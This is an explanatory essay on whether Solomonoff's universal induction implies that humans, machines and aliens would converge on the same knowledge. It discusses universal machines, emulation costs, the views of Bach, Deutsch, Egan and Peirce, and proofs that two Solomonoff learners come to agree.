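# Does universal induction imply that different intelligences would converge on the same knowledge of the world?

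## What does the argument claim?

Universal induction is the mathematical theory of an ideal learner, one that starts with no knowledge of its world and predicts what it will observe next from its past observations alone. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed it in the early 1960s by combining probability theory, which covers how a rational learner should change its beliefs as evidence comes in, with the theory of computation, which covers what a machine can calculate. Researchers use his ideal learner mostly as a standard for judging practical methods of learning. Some writers also use it to argue that if there is one best way to learn, and every general-purpose computer can in principle carry out the same calculations, then humans, machines and the inhabitants of other planets should end up knowing much the same things about the universe, provided they have similar time and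 memory, and should be able to understand one another.

### Programs, probabilities and description length

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. A computable function is a rule from inputs to outputs that some program can carry out in a finite number of steps. Addition is computable, and so is sorting whole numbers into primes and non-primes. Some well-defined rules are not computable. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

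Turing introduced the universal machine in the same paper. It is a computer that can run any program another computer can run, once it has a description of that computer. For example, a phone can play 1980s console games by running a program that imitates the console's chips. An essay from the Long Now Foundation, an American organisation devoted to long-term thinking, calls this "platform independence", since the same function can run on endlessly many kinds of hardware.

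For example, a box holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides, and someone draws a coin without looking. The prior probability of a hypothesis is its probability before the evidence, here one half for each coin. The drawn coin is then tossed three times and lands heads each time. The two-headed coin was certain to do that and the fair coin had one chance in eight, so the posterior probability of the two-headed coin, its probability after the evidence, is 8/9. (Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.) A second observer, who thinks two-headed coins are rare and starts at 1 in 100, reaches only about 7% after three heads. After ten heads the two observers are at 99.9% and 91%, and after twenty their probabilities are nearly equal. A third observer, whose prior for the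 two-headed coin is zero, stays at zero no matter how many heads come up.

Description length provides a way to set priors when the relevant frequencies are unknown. The description length of a string, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a given universal machine. A string of a thousand digits that alternates 0 and 1 has a very short program, which prints "01" five hundred times. A record of a thousand tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The length also depends on the machine, since a computer with a built-in instruction for printing the digits of pi needs a shorter program for pi than one that has to calculate them.

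A Solomonoff learner uses programs as hypotheses. It keeps every program consistent with its data and gives shorter ones more weight. The choice of universal machine determines the starting weights, which together make up the universal prior. According to the theory, the learner predicts well in any computable world, meaning any source of observations whose probabilities some program can calculate to any accuracy.

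### The premises

With these terms the argument takes only a few lines.

1. All universal machines compute the same functions.
2. Learning is computation.
3. There is an ideal way to learn from data, and capable learners approximate it.
4. All learners share one world.
5. So learners with similar time and memory reach similar knowledge of that world.

Premise 1 is a theorem about idealised machines with as much time and memory as they need. It establishes which functions a machine could compute given the right program, but not which program the machine is actually running or how long the run will take.

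Premise 2 extends the result from machines to minds, and it is a philosophical and empirical claim. If brains do something that no program can do, premise 1 doesn't apply to them. Even if they don't, a brain may run some learning program without being able to run all of them. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, accept that all programming languages can implement the same computable functions. But they think the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a universal machine can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can, doesn't cover what is distinctive about minds. Those who hold the opposite view include the novelist Greg Egan and the physicist David Deutsch. We can test premises 1 and 2 together by asking whether universal computation lets any mind learn what another can learn.

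Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) give the fullest philosophical defence of premise 3 in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. They hold that one can restate any induction problem as predicting how a sequence continues, and that Solomonoff's prior can deal with all such problems. They give the prior the same place in inductive reasoning that the standard axioms of set theory have in mathematics, and they think the problem of formalising optimal induction is arguably solved.

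Their comparison with mathematics also shows where premise 3 could fail. In their scheme, a prior is a starting assumption for induction, as the axioms about a particular subject are for deduction. Mathematicians who start from different axioms prove different theorems without anyone having made a mistake. Each universal machine has a universal prior, so "an ideal way to learn" may turn out to be a large family of ways, and the argument works only if they agree. To tell whether they do, we need to know why two Solomonoff learners come to make the same predictions and when they keep disagreeing.

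A learner receives only data from the world, and a bat and an astronomer in the same field receive very different data, so Premise 4 is less obvious than it sounds. The astronomer Carl Sagan and others have argued that extraterrestrials would share our mathematics and physics because they live under the same laws. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, rejects this "one-world, one-science" argument. He grants that an alien science would deal with the same world, but expects it to differ from ours in formulation, choice of subject matter and concepts. Premise 4 therefore raises the question of how much a learner's body, senses and location change what it can know. Action complicates this question, because a learner that acts partly chooses its own data and might do very well in its own part of the world without a model of the rest.

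The conclusion also depends on the learners having similar time and memory. No physical learner can weigh every program, so the argument must hold for bounded learners, whose time, memory and data are finite, as well as for ideal ones. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, expected aliens to think like us partly because every problem-solver faces the same ultimate limits on space, time and materials. He also described his own arguments as "very weak". Those limits could just as easily make learners differ, if two learners without enough time or memory for the best method settle for different, less demanding ones.

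### Joscha Bach's version

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach stated premises 2 and 3 using an example from his time with football-playing robots. He gave it in *Computational Meta-Psychology*, a talk at the 2015 congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association. Each robot had a model of the pitch, which it updated from the bits that its sensors delivered. When the team did not want to take the heavy robots along, they wrote a simulation of the pitch and its physics and connected the robots' software to that instead. The software worked just as well. A robot cannot distinguish the two situations, because it only ever receives the structure of the data at its interface.

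Bach thinks people are in the same position. A brain receives only nerve signals, with no direct access to matter or other people, and has to find the model that best explains those signals. According to Bach, Solomonoff was the first to solve this problem in general, with a method that combines induction and Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations), and nobody can provably do better. The method is not computable, so real learners can only approximate it.

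The last step is weaker than it sounds, because the fact that no learner can carry out the ideal method does not show that all learners come close to it or miss it in the same direction. Bach's own examples suggest that they may not. He opened with a photograph of a dress that some viewers see as white and gold and others as blue and black, which he attributed to differences in how their visual systems correct for lighting. Later he guessed that brains have a default prior probability for new concepts, and that it varies between people. Those with too low a prior stay with safe inferences, while those with too high a prior produce more theories than they can test. He also compared bodies of belief to neighbouring valleys whose inhabitants cannot follow each other's thinking unless they retrace the steps that led there. Bach told his audience that these were speculations, but they concern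 people, who have nearly identical brains and share a planet, so they give some reason to doubt that we would easily agree with aliens.

Bach also does not think that a successful learner's concepts mirror the facts. In the talk he denied that concepts can refer to things in the world, and said that meaning comes from a suitable encoding of the patterns at the interface. He repeated the point in an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, *Is the universe a computer?* (2022), saying there is no way to construct a reference arrow from a symbol to a real thing. His view therefore allows two learners to encode the same patterns differently.

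In the talk, Bach does not draw the conclusion about all minds. He came closer in a podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics* (2021). Asked whether truth depends on the mind, he answered that it will be "the same for every mind with the same properties" in information processing and modelling capacity. He added that any systems able to perform the same operations are equivalent for modelling a given domain. That is close to line 5, but it is limited to a given domain, and in the same conversation Bach said that an observer's stance defines the domain. He also said that knowledge depends on presuppositions and that things do not exist apart from a mind's division of the universe into things. He did not regard this division as arbitrary, since minds pick out what is salient and what compresses well. Compression might well be common to all good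 learners, but salience seems to depend much more on a particular animal and its needs.

### An older form of the idea

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, published in *Popular Science Monthly* in January 1878, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued that investigators would eventually agree. His example was the speed of light, which can be measured from the transits of Venus, the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, laboratory experiments or electrical measurements. The results differ at first but draw together as each investigator perfects his method. Peirce thought all scientific research was like this, and he defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". Human stubbornness might delay agreement for as long as our species lasts, but if another race with the ability and inclination to investigate arose after us, it would have to reach the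 same opinion. He answered the objection that some facts of history are lost for good by saying that nobody can know in advance which questions will stay unanswered. The chemistry of the stars, he pointed out, had seemed out of reach only a few years earlier. Peirce himself called all this a "great hope", and it is hard to see it as more than that, because he didn't specify how the learner works or put a limit on how long agreement should take. He also made agreement part of what "truth" means, so a lasting disagreement among ideal inquirers would count against there being a truth to find rather than against his thesis. Universal induction specifies a definite learner, which makes it possible to prove things about what that learner will do.

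### Four meanings of "the same knowledge"

"Similar knowledge" in line 5 can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

| Reading | Two learners have it when | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Same reach | they could in principle learn the same things | Does universal computation let any mind learn what another can learn? |
| Same predictions | they give nearly the same probabilities to the same future observations | When do Solomonoff learners agree, and what survives with limited time and memory? |
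| Same concepts | the internal variables of one can be computed from those of the other | Do learners that predict alike use the same concepts, and do trained AI systems? |
| Interoperability | one can take over and use what the other has learned | Can learners that differ pass on what they know? |

Two people can make nearly the same predictions using different concepts. For example, a fisherwoman and a hydrographer might both want to know when the tide will be high at a harbour. The fisherwoman has fished there all her life. She knows that high water comes about fifty minutes later each day and that the biggest tides follow the full and new moon, and she corrects for the wind by feel. The hydrographer adds up a few dozen regular waves, each with its own period and height, which he has fitted to years of measurements. On an ordinary day their forecasts differ by a few minutes. But nothing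 she uses corresponds to the height of his seventh wave, and nobody could calculate it from what she knows.

A tourist who arrived this morning has the same reach as both of them, since she could learn either method, but she cannot yet predict the tide at all. Having the same reach therefore means having very little in common. Stephen Wolfram gives an extreme example in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*. By his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the swirling of the atmosphere is computation as sophisticated as anything in a human mind, yet he agrees that it does not seem much like human intelligence. If he is right, equal computing power is common in nature and does not imply similar minds.

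The ideal learner of premise 3 supports the second reading at best. Rathmanner and Hutter write that, from a purely practical point of view, only the predictions matter, not the models behind them. Predictions may be enough for someone who wants to make good decisions, but they leave out most of what matters for talking to an alien, since conversation depends on concepts rather than probabilities for the next observation.

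Interoperability, the ability to use one another's knowledge, is also distinct from sharing concepts. The fisherwoman can use the hydrographer's printed table of high-water times without having heard of the waves he fitted to produce it, so some knowledge passes between people who do not share the concepts behind it. Her feel for the wind is much harder to hand over. Two hydrographers who have fitted exactly the same waves share their concepts, but they still cannot use each other's work if neither can read the script the other writes in.

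## Does universal computation let any mind learn what another can learn?

A mind that can follow any set of instructions can imitate any other mind that works by instructions, so in principle it could learn whatever that mind can learn. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), Egan said that he could program his 1988 Amiga 500 to do anything his 2008 iMac did, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that something similar holds for minds. Aliens with a billion years' head start might think faster or have more facts at hand, but he thought they would rely on the same general-purpose tools as us. He believed that with enough patience and "a very large notebook", we could understand whatever they told us.

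Corbin (2002), in *Universality of Human Intelligence*, had posted much the same conjecture to a mailing list. He called an entity "universally intelligent" if it could understand anything, given enough time. He thought most people cross that threshold at around 14 or 16, when they have learned to condense their earlier thinking into sentences they can use in further thinking. He compared his conjecture to the Church-Turing thesis because people have looked in vain for a counterexample to either. But the Church-Turing thesis has stronger support than the lack of a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains that logicians defined calculation in several very different ways, and all their definitions covered the same functions. Nobody has comparable evidence about understanding. A person who met an idea beyond human understanding might also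 take it for nonsense, and so not recognize it as a counterexample.

David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that all thinking is computation and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise. He told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files II*, that visitors from Alpha Centauri might have computers with more speed or memory than ours, but none that could compute anything ours cannot.

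This also applies to a laptop, which is a universal machine but, on Deutsch's view, needn't understand anything. His distinctive claim is that people are universal explainers, able to create an explanation of anything that has one. In an interview with Nautilus, he said that any beings elsewhere who can create new explanations are like us in the most important way. He thinks explaining is something a particular kind of program does. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he wrote that the universality of computation guarantees that such a program can exist, but that nobody knew how to write it.

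Both claims go beyond Turing's proof that his universal machine can compute whatever any other Turing machine can. In 1985 Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a completely different claim from Turing's. Deutsch accepts that his proposal is a claim about physics, and told Naval that it could be false if quantum theory is wrong. Most people who think brains are computers rely on a similar claim.

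Deutsch has a separate argument for the claim about explanation, which he gave to the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview for Conversations with Tyler (2021). He grants that we never understand anything fully, but says that if the universe set a limit beyond which we could not improve our understanding, whatever lay past it might as well be the work of Zeus. This argument is weak, because a limit can come from the learner rather than from the universe. When Cowen said that the universe is incomprehensible to a cat, Deutsch replied that everything is, and the cat's limit has no supernatural cause. To rule out a similar limit for humans, he needs explaining to be an ability that a creature has either completely or not at all. There is little evidence for this, because we know of only one species that clearly has the ability.

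### How one machine imitates another

Suppose a woman with a notebook wants to imitate an alien's learning program. She copies the program out as a table. For each combination of state and symbol read, a row gives the symbol to write, whether to move one place left or right, and the next state. She writes the contents of the alien's memory, including the data it has received, on other pages, and keeps the current state and position in memory on a scrap of paper. She then repeatedly reads the symbol at the current position, finds the row for that symbol and the current state, makes the change the row prescribes, and updates the scrap of paper. This routine is the same for every program, which makes her a universal machine.

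She gets the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) describes a universal machine, designed by the computer scientist Fred Hennie, in which one can easily read off what the imitated machine was doing at any step. So if the alien's learning method is a program, and she gives it the same data that the alien had, her notebook will provably contain whatever the alien learned at every stage.

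Imitation takes little extra memory, because the notebook only has to hold the alien's program as well as its memory. The lecture notes *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) describe a universal machine that takes c²T steps and S + c cells of memory to imitate a program of length c that runs for T steps in S cells. Imitating a 1,000-symbol program that runs for a million steps would take a trillion steps and 1,000 extra cells. In 1966, Hennie and Richard Stearns found a faster method that takes a constant multiple of T log T steps, which for the same program is about 20 million steps times the constant.

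Less convenient machines need more steps. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), a survey of machines with very few states and symbols, describes some that need about t² steps to imitate t steps of another machine. For some forty years, the best known bound for certain other small machines, including one of Minsky's, was exponential, meaning that it doubled each time t grew by a fixed amount. Woods lowered it to roughly t⁸ in *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines*, and the survey reports a later improvement to roughly t⁴. Theorists call such slowdowns polynomial, meaning that they grow no faster than a fixed power of t, and usually treat them as acceptable, but they can still be enormous. If t is a million, t⁴ is 10²⁴, and a computer performing a billion steps a second would need about 30 million years to finish.

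The general principle is the invariance thesis of Slot and van Emde Boas, that all "reasonable" machines can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown and a constant-factor increase in memory. *The Weak Call-By-Value λ-Calculus is Reasonable for Both Time and Space* (2019) proves that this holds for a system that computes by substituting expressions into one another and looks nothing like a Turing machine. The word "reasonable" is vague, as *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) acknowledges. For example, some models add numbers of any size in one step, while real computers take longer to add longer numbers.

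Dershowitz and Falkovich (2012), in *A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, prove the part about time for algorithms that are sequential, deterministic and non-interactive. A brain is parallel and noisy, and it constantly interacts with its surroundings, so their proof doesn't cover it directly. Parallelism and noise probably don't matter much, because a machine can simulate the parts of a brain one after another and use random numbers for the noise.

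Quantum computers are the likely exception on time. They compute the same functions as ordinary computers, but for some tasks nobody knows how to simulate them on an ordinary computer without an exponential slowdown. For example, a quantum computer could find the prime factors of a large number in polynomial time. The best known ordinary methods take far longer, though nobody has proved that a fast one doesn't exist. Barnum (2012), reviewing Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, credits Deutsch with showing that quantum interference can make a computer more powerful than a classical one. If an alien thought with a quantum computer, a notebook could be far too slow for us to follow its thinking, but we might build a quantum computer and use that instead. Human brains probably don't rely on quantum computation. In his essay for the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch wrote that he and most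 researchers in quantum computation doubt that quantum effects explain what is unique about human brains.

Egan mentions the exception for real time only in passing, but it is a serious one. A person who performs one step a second needs about twelve days to do what a computer performing a million steps a second does in one second. If an alien brain needed 10¹⁵ steps for a second of thought, imitating that second by hand would take over 30 million years. Petters and Jung include interaction and real-time operation among the features of minds that the Church-Turing thesis leaves out. They also point out that in ordinary life a learner's actions affect what it senses next. Someone with a notebook can work through recorded data as slowly as she likes, but she cannot learn to return a serve by imitating a tennis player's brain, because the ball will have gone past before she finishes the first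 step. She could simulate the ball and the court as well, but she would need a model of them that somebody had already learned.

### Running a program without understanding it

Anyone can run Wolfram's program "rule 30" on squared paper. It starts from a row of black and white cells and fills in the next row below. A new cell is black if exactly one of two conditions holds: the cell above and to its left is black, or at least one of the cells directly above and above to the right is black. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern irregular enough to serve as a good source of pseudorandom numbers. Yet Wolfram says we don't really understand even fairly basic things about it.

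The philosopher John Searle based his 1980 Chinese Room argument on a similar gap. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room, using a rulebook to answer incoming Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. Even if his replies were perfect, he would not understand a word. This is unsurprising given Turing's notion of calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a method counts as effective only if it requires no insight or ingenuity from the person following it.

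Deutsch gave an example from nature on Conversations with Tyler. Wild gorillas learn from one another a sequence of hand movements for opening a difficult kind of nut. Some have a thumb injury that makes one of the movements useless. The primatologist Richard Byrne observed that these gorillas still make that movement every time, so they have learned the procedure without learning what each part is for.

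The usual reply to Searle is that the man, the rulebook and the symbols together understand Chinese, even though the man alone does not. If this is right, the woman with the notebook has created a second mind that has some alien knowledge, but she doesn't have it herself. Petters and Jung instead accept Searle's argument for closed programs, which take an input and return an output, but deny that it applies to every system that interacts with its surroundings. Their reply would not help the woman either, since her emulation is a closed program.

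Egan may have meant something less mechanical, where the aliens explain their ideas and we use the notebook as mathematicians do, to keep track of an argument too long to hold in one's head. Deutsch must mean something like this too, since he thinks that understanding consists of explanations, which a person doesn't acquire just by following rules. On this reading, the Chinese Room doesn't count against their claim. But the claim no longer follows from Turing's theorem, and the main evidence for it is how much people have understood so far.

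### Does the notebook count?

A universal machine needs as much memory as its program demands. A brain's memory is limited, so an unaided brain is not strictly universal, and neither is a computer without external storage. Harald Striepe, a reader who commented on Egan's interview, argued that memory limits matter even when a person can store information in a notebook, because a mind needs enough working memory to model many things at once if it is to grasp a complex set of relationships.

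Striepe's point fails for calculation. Turing assumed that a human calculator can recognise only a limited number of symbols and take in only a few squares of paper at a time. He argued that this is enough, because the calculator can shift attention and look again. A small working memory slows calculation but doesn't make any of it impossible.

Understanding may be different. Corbin would answer that we get around our small working memory with verbal shorthand. A student who has learned what "acceleration" means can use the word in a sentence about forces without reviewing the definition. This works well when the material has a short summary. But suppose an alien theory consisted of a million facts that made sense only together and had no shorter description. A person could look up any of the facts, and a computer could apply the theory for her, but it is hard to see how she could understand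 the whole theory.

It doesn't seem to matter much whether we call the notebook part of her mind. That only decides whether we say that she can learn more with more paper, or that she and the notebook can together. Either way, there may be thoughts she can only have one piece at a time.

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) avoids some of this difficulty by asking about the scientific community instead. A person stores new memories slowly and eventually dies, but Hall sees no upper limit on what science can learn in the long run. He thinks the average individual may fall just short of a universal ability to learn. He also notes that nobody can visualise a four-dimensional object, yet people find ways to represent such objects and predict their properties, and it gets easier with practice. This example counts against Striepe.

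### Finding the program

Emulation requires someone to supply a program, and Turing's theorem does not cover how a learner would come up with one. Another reader of Egan's interview illustrated this with two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka. They run on the same hardware, but Rybka is about 400 rating points stronger, so it should score about ten points in every eleven games between them.

Hall therefore separates universality of computation from what he calls universality of learning, a level of ability at which a learner can keep improving itself without limit. He gives arguments for and against the possibility of such a level. Chimpanzees learn a good deal but soon reach a limit, and stronger built-in assumptions seem to help a learner learn faster while reducing the number of things it can learn. On the other hand, Solomonoff's method can find any regularity in a string of data,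 and nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations to it. Hall calls this result only suggestive, because the method is not computable.

One way to find the program is to try them all. A universal machine can list every program in order of length, then run the first program for one step, the first two for two steps each, the first three for three steps each, and so on. This keeps it from getting stuck on a program that never stops. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs, including the alien's. The argument is sound in principle, but there are about 10^301 programs exactly 1,000 bits long. How much a learner can find in the time it has is a question for the theory of bounded learners.

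The searcher also has to recognise the right program when it comes up. Solomonoff's learner can rely on its weights for this. Deutsch agrees that understanding is a search through a space of ideas far too large to exhaust, but he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in denying that any criterion of truth, or even of probable truth, can guide it. He also objects that Bayesian updating can only choose among guesses already made. This is a fair objection to real learners, but an ideal Solomonoff learner starts with every computable hypothesis, so it never needs a new one. Deutsch therefore supports one step in the argument that all minds converge, the step from universal machines to minds, but denies that there is a formula for learning that they could all approximate.

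### Equal computers, different knowledge

Wolfram starts from much the same premise as Egan but draws a different lesson. According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the weather is computationally equivalent to human thought, so one could in principle translate between the two. He bases this principle on experiments with simple programs rather than on a proof. But he doubts that we could always translate in practice, because the systems may be too different. He suggests that a dog may have something like the human idea of excitement, but that it is unclear what excitement would be for the weather. He thinks minds communicate through concepts robust enough to carry over from one way of computing to another, and universality doesn't guarantee that any two minds share such concepts.

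A storm also differs from the woman with the notebook in that nobody knows how to give it a program and read off the result. The same is true of an earthworm. The emulation argument applies only to a learner that can take in arbitrary instructions and carry them out. One of Egan's readers objected that worms have neurons like ours and should therefore, by Egan's reasoning, be able to understand us, but having similar parts is not enough to meet this condition.

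Two such learners can learn the same things if they can add memory as they need it, if the task has no deadline, and if each either receives the other's program or has time to search for it. We also have to count whatever ends up in a learner's notebook as something it has learned. People with paper and computers come close to meeting the condition on memory. They are most likely to fail the condition on time, which gets harder to meet the more the alien's brain can do in a second.

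Minds with the same capacity to learn can still know very different things. Deutsch himself thinks that early humans had the same mental potential as people today but discovered almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years, because their cultures trained children never to depart from what their elders did. His explanation is speculative, but if he is right about their potential, people who could have learned quantum theory spent their lives making the same stone tools as their grandparents.

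## Why do two Solomonoff learners come to make the same predictions?

Solomonoff learners suit the argument better than early humans because they all use their capacity to learn in the same way. They differ only in the universal machine that fixes their prior. One can prove, using little more than logarithms, that if two of them observe the same computable world, their predictions both come close to the true probabilities and therefore to each other.

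### The universal prior

Suppose someone feeds coin flips to a universal machine U in place of a program. Usually nothing interesting comes out, but now and then the flips happen to spell out a program that prints something orderly. The universal prior of a string x, written M_U(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. A particular ten-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−10), because each of its bits has to match a flip. So:

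M_U(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output on U begins with x

To avoid double counting, *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) adds the condition that a program p counts only if it no longer produces x when its last bit is removed. Each extra bit halves a program's weight.

The learner predicts by dividing one of these sums by another. After seeing x, it assigns probability M_U(x1) / M_U(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1. This is the fraction of the total weight of programs whose output begins with x that belongs to those that print 1 next.

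Two toy machines, U and V, have only the same four programs. Program A prints 1s forever, B alternates 1 and 0, C repeats 110, and D prints 111 and then 0s forever. On U, they are 2, 3, 4 and 5 bits long, so their weights are 8/32, 4/32, 2/32 and 1/32. On V, they are 4, 2, 3 and 5 bits long, so their weights are 2/32, 8/32, 4/32 and 1/32. The stream turns out to be 1111.

| Seen so far | Programs left | Probability of 1 next, on U | Probability of 1 next, on V |
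|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 11/15, or 73% | 7/15, or 47% |
| 11 | A, C, D | 9/11, or 82% | 3/7, or 43% |
| 111 | A, D | 8/9, or 89% | 2/3, or 67% |
| 1111 | A | 100% | 100% |

The two learners start out favouring different bits but agree completely after four observations. If the fourth bit had been 0, they would have agreed completely on D instead, the longest program on both machines. But on a real universal machine, there is always a program that prints exactly as many 1s as have appeared so far and then switches to 0s, so a real Solomonoff learner approaches certainty without reaching it.

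### Why the learner makes few mistakes

Suppose first that the world is deterministic and that some 100-bit program on U prints its endless stream. That program always fits the data, so M_U of the observed string never drops below 2^(−100). But whenever the learner gives a probability of one half or less to the bit that actually comes next, M_U of the observed string at least halves. It starts at 1 or less, so the learner can do this at most 100 times.

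If the shortest program for the same stream on V is 400 bits long, the learner on V makes at most 400 such mistakes. Whenever the two learners favour different bits, one of them is mistaken, so this happens at most 500 times, however long the stream runs.

In a world with some randomness, a learner never stops making mistakes. Even someone who knew that a coin was fair would call half the tosses wrong. So we measure how far the learner's probabilities are from the true ones, which requires the universal prior to cover random worlds as well.

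M_U covers worlds that involve chance, because U's input is a series of fair coin flips. Suppose a certain ten-bit instruction tells U to copy the rest of its input to its output. If the flips begin with this instruction, which happens with probability 2^(−10), the output is a series of fair coin tosses. So M_U(x) is at least 2^(−10) times the probability of x under fair coin tosses. Other programs turn fair flips into other kinds of chance. For example, a program can print a 1 with probability one quarter by reading two flips and printing 1 only if both are heads. For every computable world, some program turns fair flips into outputs with that world's probabilities.

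Write μ(x) for the probability that a computable world μ gives to the string x, and K_U(μ) for its description length, here the length of the shortest program on U that turns coin flips into observations with the probabilities of μ. Then, for every string x:

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−K_U(μ)) × μ(x)

Mathematicians call this property dominance. It limits how badly the learner can do, because the probability the learner assigns to the data is always at least 2^(-K_U(μ)) times the probability assigned by someone who knows μ.

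### The proof

1. Divide μ(x) by M_U(x) and take the natural logarithm. By dominance, the result is at most K_U(μ) × ln 2, or about 0.69 for each bit of description length. This holds for strings of any length.

2. The probability of a whole string is the product of the predictions made along the way, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. So the quantity in step 1 is a sum with one term for each observation, namely the logarithm of the true probability of that observation divided by the learner's probability for it.

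3. Now average over the streams that μ might produce. Given the past, the average value of a single term is the relative entropy of the learner's prediction, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only if the two predictions are identical. So the relative entropies, added up over the whole endless stream, come to at most K_U(μ) × ln 2 on average.

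4. For a stream of bits, relative entropy is at least twice the square of the difference between the two probabilities. (This is a case of Pinsker's inequality. For example, if the true probability is 0.5 and the learner's is 0.4, the relative entropy is 0.0204 and twice the squared difference is 0.02.) The squared differences therefore add up to at most ½ × K_U(μ) × ln 2 on average.

5. An endless sum of non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms shrink towards zero. So, with probability one, the learner's predictions approach the true probabilities.

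If the description length is 100 bits, the total in step 3 is about 69 and the total in step 4 is about 35. These limits on the learner's total error stay the same however long the stream runs.

*On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) gives the same constant for Solomonoff's theorem as step 4, but adds a second constant that doesn't depend on μ. Hutter needs the second constant because he measures μ by the shortest program that calculates its probabilities, and turning that program into one that produces observations takes some extra bits. For streams with more than two symbols, he proves a similar result for the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities, with a limit of K(μ) × ln 2, without the factor of one half.

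The learner's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than one, because some programs print x and then stop, or go on calculating forever without printing anything else. Their weight counts towards M_U(x) but not towards either continuation. One can rescale the two probabilities to add up to one, which Solomonoff calls normalising. The proof works with or without rescaling. Rescaling never lowers the probability of a string, so dominance still holds with the same constant or a better one. Without rescaling, the missing weight only makes the relative entropy larger, so step 4 still holds. Solomonoff preferred the normalised learner because its constant is smaller, in his view much smaller. However, Hutter notes that no program can approximate the normalised version from below, with estimates that only ever rise, as one can for the original M_U.

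### Two learners and 34,700 disagreements

Agreement between learners follows from the triangle inequality. At each step, the gap between the two learners' probabilities is at most the sum of their errors, where a learner's error is the gap between its probability and the true one. The squared gap between the learners is therefore at most twice the sum of their squared errors.

A world with randomness in it could have the same description lengths as before, 100 bits on U and 400 bits on V. The two lengths can differ by no more than the translation constant between the machines. On average, the first learner's squared errors add up to at most 34.7, and the second's to at most 138.6. The squared gaps between their predictions therefore add up to at most 2 × (34.7 + 138.6), or about 347, on average. A slightly more careful argument lowers this bound to 312.

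Each step at which the two predictions differ by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so there are at most about 34,700 such steps on average. If the learners received one bit a second and had all these disagreements at the start, the disagreements would end in under ten hours. Differences of more than 0.01 could occur at up to about 3.5 million steps, which would last 40 days. These are averages over the streams the world might produce. An unlucky stream can have more disagreements, but at least nine streams in ten have no more than ten times the average.

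The bound limits how many of these steps there are, but not when they occur. Solomonoff gives the example of a learner that is asked about algebra until its errors are very small. When the questions suddenly switch to linguistics, its errors jump. This is consistent with the theorem because a world that contains both subjects has a longer description than one with algebra alone, and the bound on total error is larger when the description is longer.

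He nevertheless concluded that the error on the nth bit must shrink faster than 1/n. Hutter rejects the same claim in a standard textbook, because the errors needn't shrink steadily. Even in a stream of only 1s, the learner's confidence rises and falls. Just before the trillionth bit, it has to give significant weight to a short program that prints 1s until the trillionth bit and then switches to 0s. At most nearby positions, the learner is more confident, because the position takes more bits to describe and the program that switches there is therefore longer. So however long two learners have agreed, they can't be sure that they won't disagree again. They would need to know the description length of their world and how much of the allowance they had already used, and they can't learn either from their data.

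### The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins

Other kinds of learners can also come to agree. Vovk (2007) writes in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* that a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins appears to be the first general result about successful forecasters coming to agree. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture for economists, states the theorem for two learners, P and Q, who watch the same stream. If P gives positive probability to every event to which Q does, then Q assigns probability one to the two learners' probabilities converging. If the condition also holds in the other direction, each learner is certain in advance that they will come to agree.

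The condition, called absolute continuity, is strict because "every event" includes events that no finite amount of data can settle. Suppose P gives heads a probability of 1/3 on every toss of a coin, whatever the earlier results, and Q gives it 2/3. Both give positive probability to every finite series of tosses. But P gives probability zero to the event that the share of heads converges to 2/3, and Q gives it probability one. The condition therefore fails, and their predictions never get closer, however many times the coin is tossed.

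The theorem also implies that the learners come to agree about the whole infinite future, not just the next bit. For example, they come to agree about whether every raven anyone ever observes will be black.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for this strong kind of merging. Suppose it fails, so that there is a series of events whose probability shrinks to zero under P but stays above, say, 10% under Q. If P and Q had merged by some date, their probabilities for all these events would be nearly equal after almost any history up to that date. There are only finitely many such histories, and P gives each of them positive probability, so after each of them P's probability for the later events in the series is close to zero. Q's probability for those events would then also have to be close to zero, which contradicts the assumption that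 it stays above 10%.

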